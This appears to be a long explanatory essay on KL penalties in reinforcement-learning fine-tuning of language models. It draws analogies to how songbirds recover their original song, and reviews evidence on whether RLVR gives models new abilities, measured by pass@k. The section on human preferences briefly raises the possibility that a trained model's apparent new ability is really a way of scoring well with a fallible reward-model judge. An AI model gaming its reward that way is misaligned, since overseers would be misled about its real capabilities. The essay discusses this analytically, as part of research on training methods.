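Korbak and colleagues use this reading to argue that ordinary reinforcement learning is the wrong description of the task. If reward is all that matters, the best policy always gives the single highest-scoring answer, even when hundreds of others are nearly as good. A language model should produce varied text, so this would be a bad result even if training worked perfectly. In their view, the penalty helps define the behaviour developers want, and reinforcement learning is only one way to approximate that behaviour.

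One weakness of the analogy is that developers choose beta, whereas in Bayes' rule the observations determine how strong the evidence is. If developers halve beta from 0.2 to 0.1, the factor rises from 148 to about 22,000, although nobody has learned anything new about which answer is better. Training again on the same reward, with the previous result as the new reference, has a similar effect because the same evidence counts each time. With beta at 0.2, the one-in-a-million answer would reach about 2 per cent after two runs and 77 per cent after three.

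### Training without a penalty

Many recent training runs have no KL penalty, especially those in which a program checks the answers. DAPO, a 2025 recipe for training reasoning models, omits it on the grounds that these models have to move far from their starting point. Developers also need the safeguard less when a program checks the answers, and without it they don't have to run a second model.

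In *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026) trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a penalty, on general questions scored by a reward model and, separately, on programming problems scored by tests. With a fixed penalty, the model's divergence from the reference soon levelled off and its reward stopped improving. Without one, the reward rose for a while, then dropped suddenly as the divergence rose sharply. They call this distribution collapse, in which a model starts producing incoherent text.

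The formula predicts this levelling off, since the best policy for a given beta lies at a fixed distance from the reference. A smaller beta would increase that distance, so the experiment does not show that every penalty would keep a model this close to the reference.

Ma and colleagues propose pulling the model towards corrected versions of its own latest answers. The reference model repeats each new answer word for word if it detects no problem, and otherwise makes the smallest correction it can. Training then makes the corrected answer more probable, but only if it scores higher than the original. With this method, the reward kept rising while the model moved further from the reference model.

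They also tried the method on a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters. On four Python programming tests, the model did 30.8 per cent better on average, in relative terms, than the same model trained with DAPO. Since DAPO normally has no KL penalty, this comparison is better evidence that the corrections help than that a fixed reference does harm.

### Why a model may stay close anyway

Reinforcement learning can leave a model near its starting point even without a penalty for moving away. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, taught language models new tasks, such as mathematics and tool use, through either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning without an explicit penalty. At equal success on the new task, the models trained by reinforcement had lost less of their other abilities. The best predictor of how much a model had forgotten was its KL divergence from the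 original model, measured on the new task.

One explanation is that reinforcement learning is usually *on-policy*, meaning the model trains on answers it has just produced. Training makes some of these answers more likely and others less likely, but all of them were already fairly likely. The demonstrations in supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, may be unlike anything the model would have written.

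Suppose a model solves a problem 25 per cent of the time, 20 per cent with algebra and 5 per cent with a diagram. If training only removes its failures, the model will use algebra 80 per cent of the time and a diagram 20 per cent. Its divergence from the original model is $\ln 4$, or 1.39, which is the smallest possible for a policy that is always right. If it instead copies demonstrations that all use diagrams, it will be just as accurate, but its divergence will be $\ln 20$, or 3.00.

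The KL solution approaches the same 80-to-20 split as beta shrinks towards zero, because both methods receive the same reward and so have their probabilities multiplied by the same factor. In theory, then, even a tiny penalty preserves the proportions among correct answers when the reward is right-or-wrong. Actual training preserves them less reliably, because a common answer gets more updates than a rare one.

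Shenfeld and colleagues also tested whether staying close to a network's original behaviour itself protects older abilities. They used a small network that labelled images of digits and accepted any even label for an even digit and any odd label for an odd one, so many different labellings were perfect. They worked out which of these was closest to the network's original behaviour and used it for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning. So reinforcement learning seems to protect older abilities because it tends to find solutions close to the original behaviour, and imitation can protect them too if the examples are close enough to that behaviour.

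Anil and colleagues found that a simpler method exactly solves a KL-penalised problem, even though developers add no penalty. In this method, a model produces two answers, and developers train it on whichever scores higher. The reward in the equivalent problem is proportional to the logarithm of the share of answers that a given answer would beat, rather than being the original score. One round of training can at most double an answer's probability, however good the answer is.

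None of this guarantees that a model will stay close to what it learned by imitation. Ma and colleagues' model also trained on its own answers, and it still collapsed when there was no penalty.

### Going back under further training

A language model's tuning may be easier to undo through further training than it was to create. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) call this property elasticity in *Language Models Resist Alignment*. Without further training, the model does not drift back towards its pretrained behaviour, because its weights stay fixed.

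In one set of experiments, researchers saved copies of a model at successive points during fine-tuning. They then trained later copies to reproduce the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier copies to reproduce the outputs of later ones. Training a later copy to reproduce earlier outputs was easier, in that the model fitted its new training data more closely.

In another set of experiments, the researchers trained models on different amounts of desirable text, such as safe answers or positive film reviews, and then on undesirable text of the same kind. The models that had seen more desirable text lost the desirable behaviour faster at first, before their decline slowed. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

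Ji and colleagues attribute this to the sizes of the datasets. In their idealised theory, when further training disturbs a model, its fit to each earlier dataset worsens in inverse proportion to that dataset's size. If the pretraining data were a thousand times larger than the fine-tuning data, the fine-tuned behaviour would deteriorate about a thousand times as much as the pretrained behaviour.

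The faster early decline in the second set of experiments need not mean that pretraining is pulling the model back, because a model that has moved further towards safe answers also has more room to decline when it trains on unsafe ones. The backward and forward comparison is less affected by this problem, since both directions span the same range of behaviour. But the main experiments used supervised fine-tuning, so they are only indirect evidence about behaviour learned by reinforcement.

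### Songs that return by themselves

After training shifts the pitch of a finch's syllable, the pitch moves back towards its original value without any new training. In five experiments on adult Bengalese finches in Warren (2012), *Neural mechanisms of hierarchically distinct forms of vocal learning in adult songbirds*, white noise shifted the pitch of a syllable and then held it at its new value over a total of 7 to 15 days. Three days after the noise stopped, the pitch had gone 84 per cent of the way back (a figure caption in the same thesis gives 81 per cent). Pitch can also return when the punishment isn't a sound. In *Shared mechanisms of auditory and non-auditory vocal learning in the songbird brain*, one bird learned a new pitch to avoid mild electrical stimulation of his skin. After six days without the stimulation, his pitches were statistically indistinguishable from those he sang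 before training.

The order of syllables returned more completely. Warren played noise over one of the transitions between syllables that a bird could make at a given point in his song, and across 13 experiments that transition became 55 per cent less common on average. Three days after the noise ended, the birds had reversed 95 per cent of the change. In one experiment, the punished transition fell from 67 per cent of renditions to 6 per cent, then rose back to 64 per cent. Birds that had learned to repeat a syllable fewer times in a row also returned to their old average.

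This return made some songs less regular. A choice between two syllables has an entropy, or unpredictability, of 0.92 bits when their probabilities are 67 and 33 per cent, but only 0.33 bits when they are 6 and 94 per cent. The maximum is 1 bit. The birds restored the original order and unpredictability, so they weren't simply settling into the most repeatable song.

No punished transition disappeared, even in four experiments that lasted at least nine days. Warren suggests that the birds reached a balance between avoiding the noise and restoring their old song. A KL penalty similarly keeps the probability of any behaviour in the reference model above zero, because a given reward can change the odds only by a finite factor.

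Results from one of Warren's birds allow a rough check of this idea. Noise over one transition lowered it from 68 to 40 per cent of renditions, cutting its odds by a factor of 3.2. In a later experiment, noise over the alternative transition at the same point in the song lowered it from 32 to 15 per cent, cutting its odds by a factor of 2.7. Under the KL solution, the two factors would be equal if the noise were equally unpleasant and the pull equally strong each time. They are close, but two experiments are far too few to test the formula, and the factor was about 32 in the experiment where the transition fell to 6 per cent.

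### A return that the bird has to learn

Birds can return to their old song even after the new one no longer depends on the circuit that first produced it. Early in pitch training, when Warren silenced LMAN, the nucleus that biases song towards better outcomes, the pitch immediately went 47 per cent of the way back to its original value. After the birds had held the new pitch for five or six days, silencing LMAN moved it only 15 per cent of the way back, which was not distinguishable from no change. By then the motor pathway could produce most of the pitch change on its own, but the pitch still returned to its original value when the noise stopped.

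Silencing LMAN during the return had the opposite effect, moving the pitch back towards the one the bird had learned in response to the noise. So the bird was using LMAN to relearn his original pitch, much as he had used it to learn the new one. The bird returned unaided in only two of these seven experiments. In the other five, experimenters used noise to drive the pitch back. Still, the results suggest that the bird keeps a record of his original song separate from his current commands, much as developers keep a frozen reference model.

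Songs also recover from damage that was not caused by rewards. When researchers distorted what adult zebra finches heard as they sang, the birds slowly began to stutter and to drop, add and alter syllables. Once they could hear themselves normally again, their original songs gradually came back. There may be a time limit, however. According to *Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird*, zebra finches did not fully recover after more than five months without normal hearing, or after 16 weeks with beads in the vocal organ.

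### What a finch needs in order to return

*Goal-directed vocal planning in a songbird* shows that time alone does not return a zebra finch's song to its original pitch after the pitch has been shifted. Researchers used noise to shift the pitch of a syllable, then muted eight birds with a tube that let air escape from an air sac, so that the vocal organ could not vibrate. When they let the birds sing again about five days later, 89 per cent of the pitch shift remained, about the same as the 91 per cent that remained in birds that had not been muted during their first two hours without noise. The muted birds began to return to their original pitch only once they were singing.

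Singing was not enough without hearing. The table gives the share of the learned pitch shift that remained after four more days in which the birds could sing:

| Birds | Could they hear themselves? | Share of the shift remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 18 untreated birds | Yes | About 1% |
| 8 birds, after muting | Yes | 30% |
| 10 birds that learned from noise and then lost their hearing | No | 50% |
| 8 deaf birds that learned from a light | No | 112% |

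The last group had lost their hearing before training. The researchers briefly switched off the lamp when these birds sang particular pitches, which works as a reward for deaf finches. The birds learned to change their pitch and then showed no sign of returning to the original.

The other deaf birds had heard themselves singing at the wrong pitch before they lost their hearing, and they did return part of the way, by a little over half a standard deviation in their first two hours of singing and by about 1.3 standard deviations four days later. The researchers conclude that a finch who has heard his error can plan a small correction and make it without hearing, but has to hear the result to go further. They acknowledge that a complicated kind of forgetting, which depends on both experience and practice, could produce the same pattern.

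Too little practice does not explain why the deaf birds fell short of a full return. They sang less than the others at first, but after nine days they had sung about 12,000 renditions, slightly more than the untreated birds had needed for a nearly full return, and 37 per cent of their shift still remained.

The closest equivalent of a KL penalty in a bird would be a pull towards the song he learned by imitation that worked even if he could not hear himself. The birds that learned while deaf showed no such pull, so a finch seems to return to that song mostly because he hears that what he is singing is wrong.

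### The finch's leak as a KL penalty

Even so, the mathematics of the two pulls can be surprisingly similar. In the model of pitch learning by Zai and colleagues, the learned shift $b$ follows the rule

$$b_t = (1-\delta)\,b_{t-1} + \alpha\,R_{t-1}\,\epsilon_{t-1}$$

As before, $\epsilon$ is the deliberate variation, $R$ the reward and $\alpha$ the learning rate. The leak $\delta$ removes a small fraction of the learned shift each time the bird sings. Zai and colleagues derive the leak from a penalty on the square of the shift, which they describe as a simple model of how a bird maintains his song.

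They don't mention KL divergence, so the next step is an original derivation, not a published result. It assumes that everything else affecting the bird's pitch stays constant. The shift comes to rest when learning adds as much, on average, as the leak takes away:

$$\alpha\,\mathbb{E}[R\,\epsilon] = \delta\,b$$

The deliberate variation follows a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. For a bell curve, $\mathbb{E}[R\epsilon]$ equals $\sigma^2$ times the rate at which the average reward improves as $b$ increases. Substituting this gives

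$$\frac{d}{db}\,\mathbb{E}[R] = \frac{\delta}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{b}{\sigma^2}$$

Now treat the bird's original variation as the reference policy and his shifted variation as the current one. These are two bell curves of the same width with centres a distance $b$ apart, and the KL divergence between them is $b^2/2\sigma^2$. Its slope is $b/\sigma^2$, which is exactly the last term in the equation. The bird therefore comes to rest where a developer's objective would also be level:

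$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \beta\, D(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \beta = \frac{\delta}{\alpha}$$

The match with a KL penalty does not mean that a finch calculates a divergence, because any pull that grows in proportion to the shift will match one if the variation is a bell curve of constant width. Constant width is a reasonable assumption, since the birds' deliberate variation hardly changed during noise training.

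The average leak was 0.0003 per rendition, so half of a learned shift would disappear in about 2,300 renditions. Untreated zebra finches sang about 616 renditions in their first two hours without noise. With this leak, the remaining shift would average 91 per cent over those two hours, the same as the measured figure. This match is only a consistency check, because Zai and colleagues fitted the leak to hearing birds that had the same kind of training.

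The leak also explains why muted birds did not return, since it acts only when a bird sings, but it does not explain the results for deaf birds. After 12,000 renditions, the average leak would leave about 3 per cent of the shift, not the 37 per cent observed, and the birds that had learned while deaf should have returned. Differences between individuals could partly explain the first mismatch, since a few birds had leaks as small as 0.0001, which would leave 30 per cent, but they could not explain the second. A better model would make the leak depend on what the bird hears.

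### Two ways to get stuck

The derivation helps to separate two reasons why a learner might fail to reach a better-paid behaviour. Measure everything in standard deviations of the bird's deliberate variation, with his original average at 0, and set beta at 0.02. Noise covers every rendition below a threshold $T$. The average push from learning is then the height of a standard bell curve, $\phi$, at the distance between the threshold and the bird's current average $m$. He comes to rest where

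$$\phi(T - m) = 0.02\,m$$

With the threshold at 5, this equation has a solution very close to 0, where almost every rendition triggers noise, and another at about 6.5, where 93 per cent avoid it. The second is much better for the bird. Counting each burst of noise as −1 and including the penalty, the bird's total is about −1.00 at the first solution and −0.49 at the second.

A bird that starts at 0 will not reach 6.5, because only about one rendition in 3.5 million would escape the noise, which leaves him almost nothing to learn from. Between the two solutions is a third, at about 3.1, where the push and the pull also balance, but the balance is unstable. The pull is stronger below that point, so he slides back towards 0, while the push is stronger above it and he moves up to 6.5.

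Raising the threshold in stages, as experimenters do with real birds, takes him past it:

| Threshold | Where the bird starts | Where he comes to rest |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | Almost exactly 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 2.1 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 4.7 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 6.5 |

The threshold of 3 is necessary. If the experimenter went straight from 0 to 5, the bird would be at 2.1, below the tipping point, and would slide back.

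Beta is the same in every row, so the penalty can't be what stops the bird in the first row. Removing it would hardly help, because he would still wait an average of three and a half years for his first escape if he sang about 2,750 renditions a day, roughly as many as the untreated zebra finches sang.

With a stronger pull, the penalty itself can keep the bird from settling near the threshold. Zai and colleagues' average leak and learning rate give a beta of about 0.1, though individual birds could differ a good deal. At 0.1, the equation for a threshold of 5 has no solution near 6.5. If an experimenter could start the bird there, most of his renditions would escape the noise, but the pull would outweigh the push and he would slide almost all the way back to 0. However gradually the experimenter raised the threshold, the bird could not settle near one higher than about 4.1.

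The bird in this model can only shift his whole bell curve up or down. The exact KL solution is not restricted in this way, and with a beta of 0.02 and a threshold of 5 it would put nearly all the probability above the threshold. So the formula for the best policy gives what a perfect search would find, but a learner that depends on its own samples may end up far from it.

The same is true of a language model. If beta were reduced from 0.2 to 0.05, the best policy would give the reference model's one-in-a-million answer more than 99 per cent of the time. But the model would still almost never sample that answer, so it would have no success to learn from. By contrast, the model constantly samples the answer that started at 1 per cent and is rewarded for it, but with beta at 0.2 the penalty keeps that answer at about 60 per cent.

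Reducing beta would help with the common answer but do almost nothing for the rare one. For the rare answer, developers would need an equivalent of the threshold at 3, such as an easier problem that the model sometimes solves and that makes the harder answer more likely.

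## Can reinforcement give a language model abilities that its prior lacked?

A language model gives every possible text some probability, so strictly speaking its imitation prior includes every answer. But a correct solution can be so improbable that nobody would ever see the model write it. To decide whether reinforcement added an ability, researchers therefore have to choose how many attempts to give the *base model*, the model before reinforcement. They usually allow between a hundred and several thousand, and they disagree about what the results mean.

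Most of the evidence comes from RLVR, in which a program checks each answer.

### How many attempts does a rare answer need?

Suppose a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt. The chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct, averaged over a set of problems, so pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The table shows how quickly the number of samples needed to find a correct answer grows as correct answers get rarer.

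| Chance of success per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of one success | Chance of any success in 8 attempts | Smallest KL divergence for always being right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 | 57% | 2.3 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 7.7% | 4.6 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 0.8% | 6.9 |
| 1 in 1 million | About 3 million | 0.0008% | 13.8 |

In training, a model often makes eight attempts at each problem. The usual algorithms compare each attempt's reward with the average for all eight, so if every attempt fails, the model learns nothing from that problem.

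Theorists often measure coverage by the average of $\pi^*(a)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)$ over the answers that a target policy $\pi^*$ would give. If the target keeps only the correct answers, in their original proportions, this average is exactly $1/p$, where $p$ is the probability that the reference policy answers correctly. The KL divergence between the target and the reference is only $\log(1/p)$. Finding a correct answer can therefore take impractically many samples even when the KL divergence is moderate.

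This problem is worst for long solutions. If a solution takes six steps and the model gets each one right a tenth of the time, it has a one-in-a-million chance of getting them all right. Training that rewards only finished solutions would need a million attempts, on average, to produce the first success. If training rewarded each step, and the model mastered each before going on to the next, the first successes at all six steps would take about 60 attempts in total.

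The table describes a single problem in isolation, but training on one problem changes a model's answers to others. A solution that starts with a probability of one in a million may therefore become much more likely after the model has practised on easier problems. The dispute is about how much this helps in practice.

### The base model catches up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions on mathematics, programming and problems involving pictures. For mathematics they used open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, most of them trained with reinforcement directly after pretraining.

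The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them on every set of problems as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics test, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 per cent ahead at 128 attempts. When the researchers trained a model themselves, its accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 per cent, while the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

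Reinforcement can raise a model's average accuracy while reducing the number of problems it solves. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, Chen Yang (2026) reports that a base model solved each of two problems from a 2024 mathematics contest in 14 of 128 attempts. After reinforcement, the model solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none. Average accuracy on the pair rose from 11 to 41 per cent, but the number of problems solved at least once fell from two to one.

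Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce. A base model given hundreds of attempts might simply guess the right number, so they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school arithmetic questions. The base model had produced at least one sound solution to 24 of these 25 problems, and the trained model to 23. The curves for programming looked much the same, and lucky guesses are even less likely there because a program has to pass a set of tests.

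Adding a KL penalty did not preserve the base model's coverage. With beta at 0.001, the trained model had about the same pass@1 as without the penalty but a much lower pass@128. By contrast, a model that learned by copying a stronger model's written solutions beat its own base model at every number of attempts.

### Longer training with a moving reference

The best-known counterexample is ProRL (2025), in which Mingjie Liu and colleagues argued that reinforcement expands what a model can solve if training lasts long enough and covers varied enough tasks. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had already learned to copy a stronger model's reasoning.

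The recipe keeps the KL penalty but periodically replaces the frozen reference with a more recent copy of the model. Each reset lets the model move further because the penalty starts again from zero. After enough resets, even a one-in-a-million answer could become common under the best policy, but the model would still have to sample that answer before learning from it.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash?*, checked ProRL question by question, with between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts per question on most tests. A later version of the model solved 48 questions that its base never solved, but it no longer solved 175 that the base had. Of the gains, 39 were outside mathematics, which fits Liu and colleagues' view that reinforcement adds most where the base model had less practice, but so were 113 of the losses.

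The results on two kinds of puzzle were very different:

| Puzzle | Base, one attempt | ProRL, one attempt | Base, many attempts | ProRL, many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colouring a graph | 12% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Counting legs | 4% | 28% | 40% | 30% |

"Many" means 2,048 attempts for the first puzzle and 1,024 for the second. On three other puzzles, ProRL stayed ahead at the largest number of attempts the researchers tried.

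The pass@k standard seems too strict for graph colouring, where by that standard ProRL learned nothing new. On a task that required solving ten equally hard puzzles in a row, the base model would succeed about six times in ten billion attempts, while ProRL would succeed 66 per cent of the time. If a program could check each puzzle separately, the base model would need only about 83 puzzle attempts in total to solve all ten. So whether a gain in reliability amounts to a new ability depends partly on whether anyone can check the steps.

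Wu and colleagues also found net losses in every other trained model they tested, though the losses were small in models with 14 billion parameters. They compared complete recipes, so their results cannot show whether ProRL's resets helped or which parts of the recipe caused the gains or losses.

### How pass@k can mislead in both directions

These models write long chains of reasoning, and testers cut the output off at a fixed number of tokens. An answer that hits the limit counts as wrong. Since base models often ramble, a tight limit can make them look less capable than they are.

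Chen Yang tested a model called DeepScaleR and its base on the same 1,000 problems with three limits on answer length. At 8,000 tokens, the base hit the limit in 31 per cent of its answers and DeepScaleR in 12 per cent, and the base never caught up. At 16,000 tokens, the base appeared to overtake DeepScaleR, but the difference could have been chance. At 32,000 tokens, the base clearly overtook it. A short limit can also favour the base. When Yang cut the limit for programming problems to 2,000 tokens, the trained models hit it more often than the base and did worse at every number of attempts tested.

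Chance affects pass@k curves more than their smoothness suggests, because neighbouring points reuse the same answers. Yang developed a test for the whole curve and applied it to nine public models at the usual token limits. Only one model narrowly showed both an early lead and a later loss, and that result disappeared after a correction for testing several models. Four of the nine were among the main examples in Yue and colleagues' paper. This weakens their evidence but doesn't refute their claim, since many of the comparisons were too small to reliably detect a loss of the size they reported, and one had only a 21 per cent chance of detecting it.

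On 1,060 new competition problems with a limit of 32,000 tokens, the picture was clearer:

| Trained model | Lead over base, one attempt | Lead over base, 128 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR, 1.5 billion parameters | +7.6 points | −2.0 points |
| ProRL, 1.5 billion | +11.4 points | −2.1 points |
| AceReason, 7 billion | +5.3 points | +0.8 points |
| Skywork-OR1, 7 billion | +3.7 points | −0.1 points |

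Only the two smaller models showed a statistically supported loss. In each, the loss came from 33 problems that the base model solved at least once and the trained model never did. The trained models usually finished their answers to these problems, and more than half the time they gave the same wrong answer.

Some of those zeros will be bad luck. A model with a 1-in-128 chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 37 per cent chance of failing all of 128 fresh attempts. But luck doesn't explain all of them. In an earlier test of ProRL, 13 of 22 such problems still had no correct answer after 4,352 attempts each. Most rare successes did not disappear, though, and the hard problems became easier on average. So the loss at high $k$ doesn't mean that reinforcement generally suppresses whatever was rare in the prior.

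In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Shan Yang (2026) divided the gain in pass@1 into parts, using 20 released models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. A trained model can finish more of its answers within the limit, be right more often when it finishes, or solve problems that its base model finished eight times and got wrong every time. Yang called this last part reach, and subtracted the problems where the reverse happened.

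At limits of 4,000 and 8,000 tokens, finishing more answers within the limit accounted for 82 per cent of the change. Where the base model already finished most of its answers, the gain was mostly in reliability. Reach added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of the four sets of physics and mathematics problems.

Yang followed up 144 physics problems that only a trained model had solved, and found just five that the base model seemed unable to solve. In many of the other cases, the base model succeeded when given more attempts. Longer training did not seem to help much either. Across the 20 models, the number of training steps had a correlation of only 0.13 with a stricter measure of reach. But the models' training also differed in data and algorithms, and all 20 started from models that had already copied long solutions from stronger ones, so they may have had less left to discover.

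### New solutions hidden by losses

A model can begin to solve new problems even as its pass@k falls. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, tracked problems that a base model had failed 256 times in a row. During training, the model began to solve some of them, mostly early on, but it stopped solving a larger number of problems that the base model had solved.

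They argue that this imbalance follows from how developers allocate training. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, it is already almost certain to solve it at least once in 256. More training on that problem can raise pass@1 but can hardly raise pass@256, and it may make the model worse at other problems.

To test this, they trained a model only on problems it had just failed eight times out of eight. Its pass@256 then rose above the base model's on the harder tests. The model could learn without any successes because each wrong answer received a reward of −1, with no subtraction of the group average, so training made the answers it had tried less likely and left more probability for the rest. Some of the problems may also have been within its reach already, since a model that solves a problem 5 per cent of the time will fail all eight attempts about two times out of three.

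The full method, which gives most weight to the problems with no successes, matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on all four tests. The largest gain was from 53.3 to 63.3 per cent on a 2025 contest with only 30 problems, so it amounts to three more problems solved. On the other three tests, the difference was less than half a percentage point. But ordinary reinforcement had reduced pass@256 by 8.5 to 9.8 points on two of those three, so even matching the base model there was an improvement.

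Deng, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration*, blame the usual KL penalty, which becomes infinite if the policy gives an answer that the reference never gives. They reversed the two policies in the formula, so that the penalty discourages the model from abandoning the reference's answers but lets it add new ones more freely. On problems from the same 2025 contest that a 7-billion-parameter base model had never solved, pass@1024 was 17 per cent with the usual penalty and 22 per cent with the reversed one. It reached 48 per cent only when they also adjusted the reference according to reward, making the reference less selective where answers scored badly.

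The usual penalty did not confine the model completely, since its figure was above zero. As Wu and colleagues point out, a language model's probabilities are never exactly zero, so the strict version of the argument doesn't apply. These results come from only a handful of problems, but they suggest that developers can influence how much reinforcement adds, so a low figure for one training recipe is not a general limit.

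### Copying a little of the skill first

If the prior's coverage is the limit, copying a few examples first should help a model learn more from reinforcement. *Select and Improve* (2026) tested this with chains of algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Some models copied two-part chains during supervised fine-tuning, while others copied only the separate parts. Reinforcement then used chains of three to five parts.

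The models that had copied two-part chains improved substantially on the longer ones. Those that had seen only the parts did not improve at all, even though they could do each part. So reinforcement extended the skill of combining parts to chains longer than any in the examples, but only in models that had already seen examples of parts being combined.

An earlier study came to the opposite conclusion, that reinforcement can teach a model to combine skills it has only separately. *Select and Improve* acknowledges the conflict without resolving it. Coverage might explain it, because reinforcement can reward a combination only if the model sometimes produces it by accident. Whether the model does so could easily depend on the model and the wording of the problem.

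Other results on combining skills are also mixed. *Composition-RL* (2026) trained models on pairs of linked problems and tested them on chains of three. A 4-billion-parameter model trained this way solved 69.4 per cent of the chains, compared with 40.3 per cent for one trained on single problems. Larger models improved too. *OMEGA* (2025) found that reinforcement on separate mathematical skills often did little for problems that combined them. For example, training on greatest common divisors and on the roots of polynomials did not help with problems that needed both. Accuracy stayed near zero in most tests that required a new strategy.

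Even the improvement on three-part chains may come partly from greater reliability. If the three parts succeed or fail independently, 40.3 per cent on the whole chain means about 74 per cent on each part, and 69.4 per cent means about 89 per cent. A model that only became more accurate on each part could show the same gain. Researchers would need to measure accuracy on each part to tell whether the model had also learned something about linking them.

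Comparisons between copying and reinforcement from the same starting point are more consistent. Chen Yang trained several versions of one 1.5-billion-parameter model and tested them on 3,000 new problems:

| Training | Lead over base, one attempt | Lead over base, 4,096 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement, 8 attempts per problem | About +23 points | −0.6 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning | About +12 points | +0.8 points |

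The last column corresponds to 17 fewer problems solved and 24 more. All four reinforced versions fell behind the base model at about 200 attempts, and a KL penalty ten times weaker made little difference. Wu and colleagues found a similar pattern in a larger model. On Minerva, the reinforced version scored 40.8 per cent with one attempt, compared with 36.0 per cent for the fine-tuned version. With 256 attempts, the fine-tuned version led by 66.9 to 55.2 per cent.

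Fine-tuning has an advantage here because it trains the model on solutions somebody else has already found, while in reinforcement learning the model has to find them itself. The two methods therefore seem to be good at different things, which is one reason developers use both.

### Is reinforcement only making the model more confident?

People use "sharpening" to mean either making a model more likely to give the answer it already favours or making it more likely to give correct answers that it already gives sometimes. Suppose a model answers correctly 20 per cent of the time and otherwise gives the same wrong answer. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them, a simple way to make the model more confident, reduces the probability of the correct answer to 6 per cent. With a reward of 1 for being right and a beta of 0.2, the best policy raises it to 97 per cent.

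In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) compared the two effects in the same training system. They rewarded one group of models for correct answers and another for answers to which the base model assigned high probability, whether or not those answers were correct.

A Qwen model with 3 billion parameters scored 66.9 per cent on a standard set of 500 mathematics problems when trained with the reward for correctness. With the reward for confidence, its score rose to 63.5 per cent and then fell to 19.6 per cent. Every extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so the confidence reward favoured very short answers. When the researchers fixed the length, the final score was 60.0 per cent.

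On the easier tests, rewarding confidence alone sometimes worked nearly as well as rewarding correctness. On harder contest problems, with a newer 4-billion-parameter model, rewarding correctness was consistently better. Two methods that pick out a model's most probable answers without training did worse than ordinary sampling.

This is good evidence that the content of the reward matters, at least for models of this size. It does not settle the dispute about new abilities, because the comparison used one attempt per problem. A trained model's improvement could come entirely from giving more often the correct answers that its base model already gave 1 per cent of the time.

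Studies of what changes inside a model don't settle the question either. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 patterns of internal activity that had no measurable link with reasoning early in training but had one by the end, and took them as evidence that reinforcement built something new. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) examined how models internally represent errors in arithmetic and concluded that reinforcement changed the output but not those representations. Both could be right, since they examined different things. And a new internal pattern might only make a model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

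### Proofs that no human had written

In 2026, AI systems whose training includes reinforcement proved conjectures that had been open for decades. In November, for example, Anthropic and OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP from the late 1970s. No human text contained these proofs, so a system that starts by copying people is not limited to what people already know.

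The proofs do not show which stage of training supplied the ability. Pretraining may have given the models most of the necessary ideas, and reinforcement may have made them reliable enough to combine those ideas over a very long argument. The number of attempts also matters, because when a program can check proofs, a system that succeeds once in a million attempts can make a million and keep the one that works. To separate these explanations, developers would have to give the base model the same tools and number of attempts.

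The proofs are also a reason not to generalize too far from the pass@k results. Those results come from open models with at most 32 billion parameters, tested mostly on short problems with known answers.

### What carries over to human preferences?

Coverage limits RLHF in the same way, because a reward model can only score answers that the language model writes. This limit may matter less in practice, though, because much of what people prefer, such as clear and direct answers, is probably already common in a fine-tuned model's output.

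A reward model also gives partial credit. A program that checks proofs gives every failed proof a zero, while a reward model can score one bad essay above another, so the language model can learn even when all its answers are poor. In principle, this could lead it step by step towards answers it would almost never have written at the start.

Whether reinforcement from human preferences can add new abilities is an open question, since all the training experiments in this dispute used checkable answers. The same test would be hard to run on preferences. Pass@1024 is easy to compute when a program can recognise a correct answer, but for essays a judge would have to find the best of 1,024, and a reward model acting as judge can be wrong. An apparent new ability might then be a new way of scoring well with the judge. Mittal and colleagues note that this is why developers have mainly used the KL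 penalty on tasks of this kind.

### Extending the range in stages

Tumer and Brainard used noise to change the pitch of a syllable in the song of Bengalese finches. By moving the pitch threshold for the noise in steps, they pushed the syllable beyond its original range. The finches gained a new ability by the standard that researchers apply to language models, but they also lost coverage, because they stopped singing the original pitches while the noise continued.

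The two-part chains in *Select and Improve* served much the same purpose for language models as the early thresholds did for the birds, although the models got their first examples by copying and the birds produced theirs by varying their own song. Both learners could go well beyond their starting points if they already sometimes succeeded at the current stage.

When a stage was missing, none of Toutounji and colleagues' zebra finches moved its syllable to a target four semitones away, but most reached the target by using a different sound that was already closer to it. A language model that fails with one method may similarly succeed by switching to another that it already uses occasionally.

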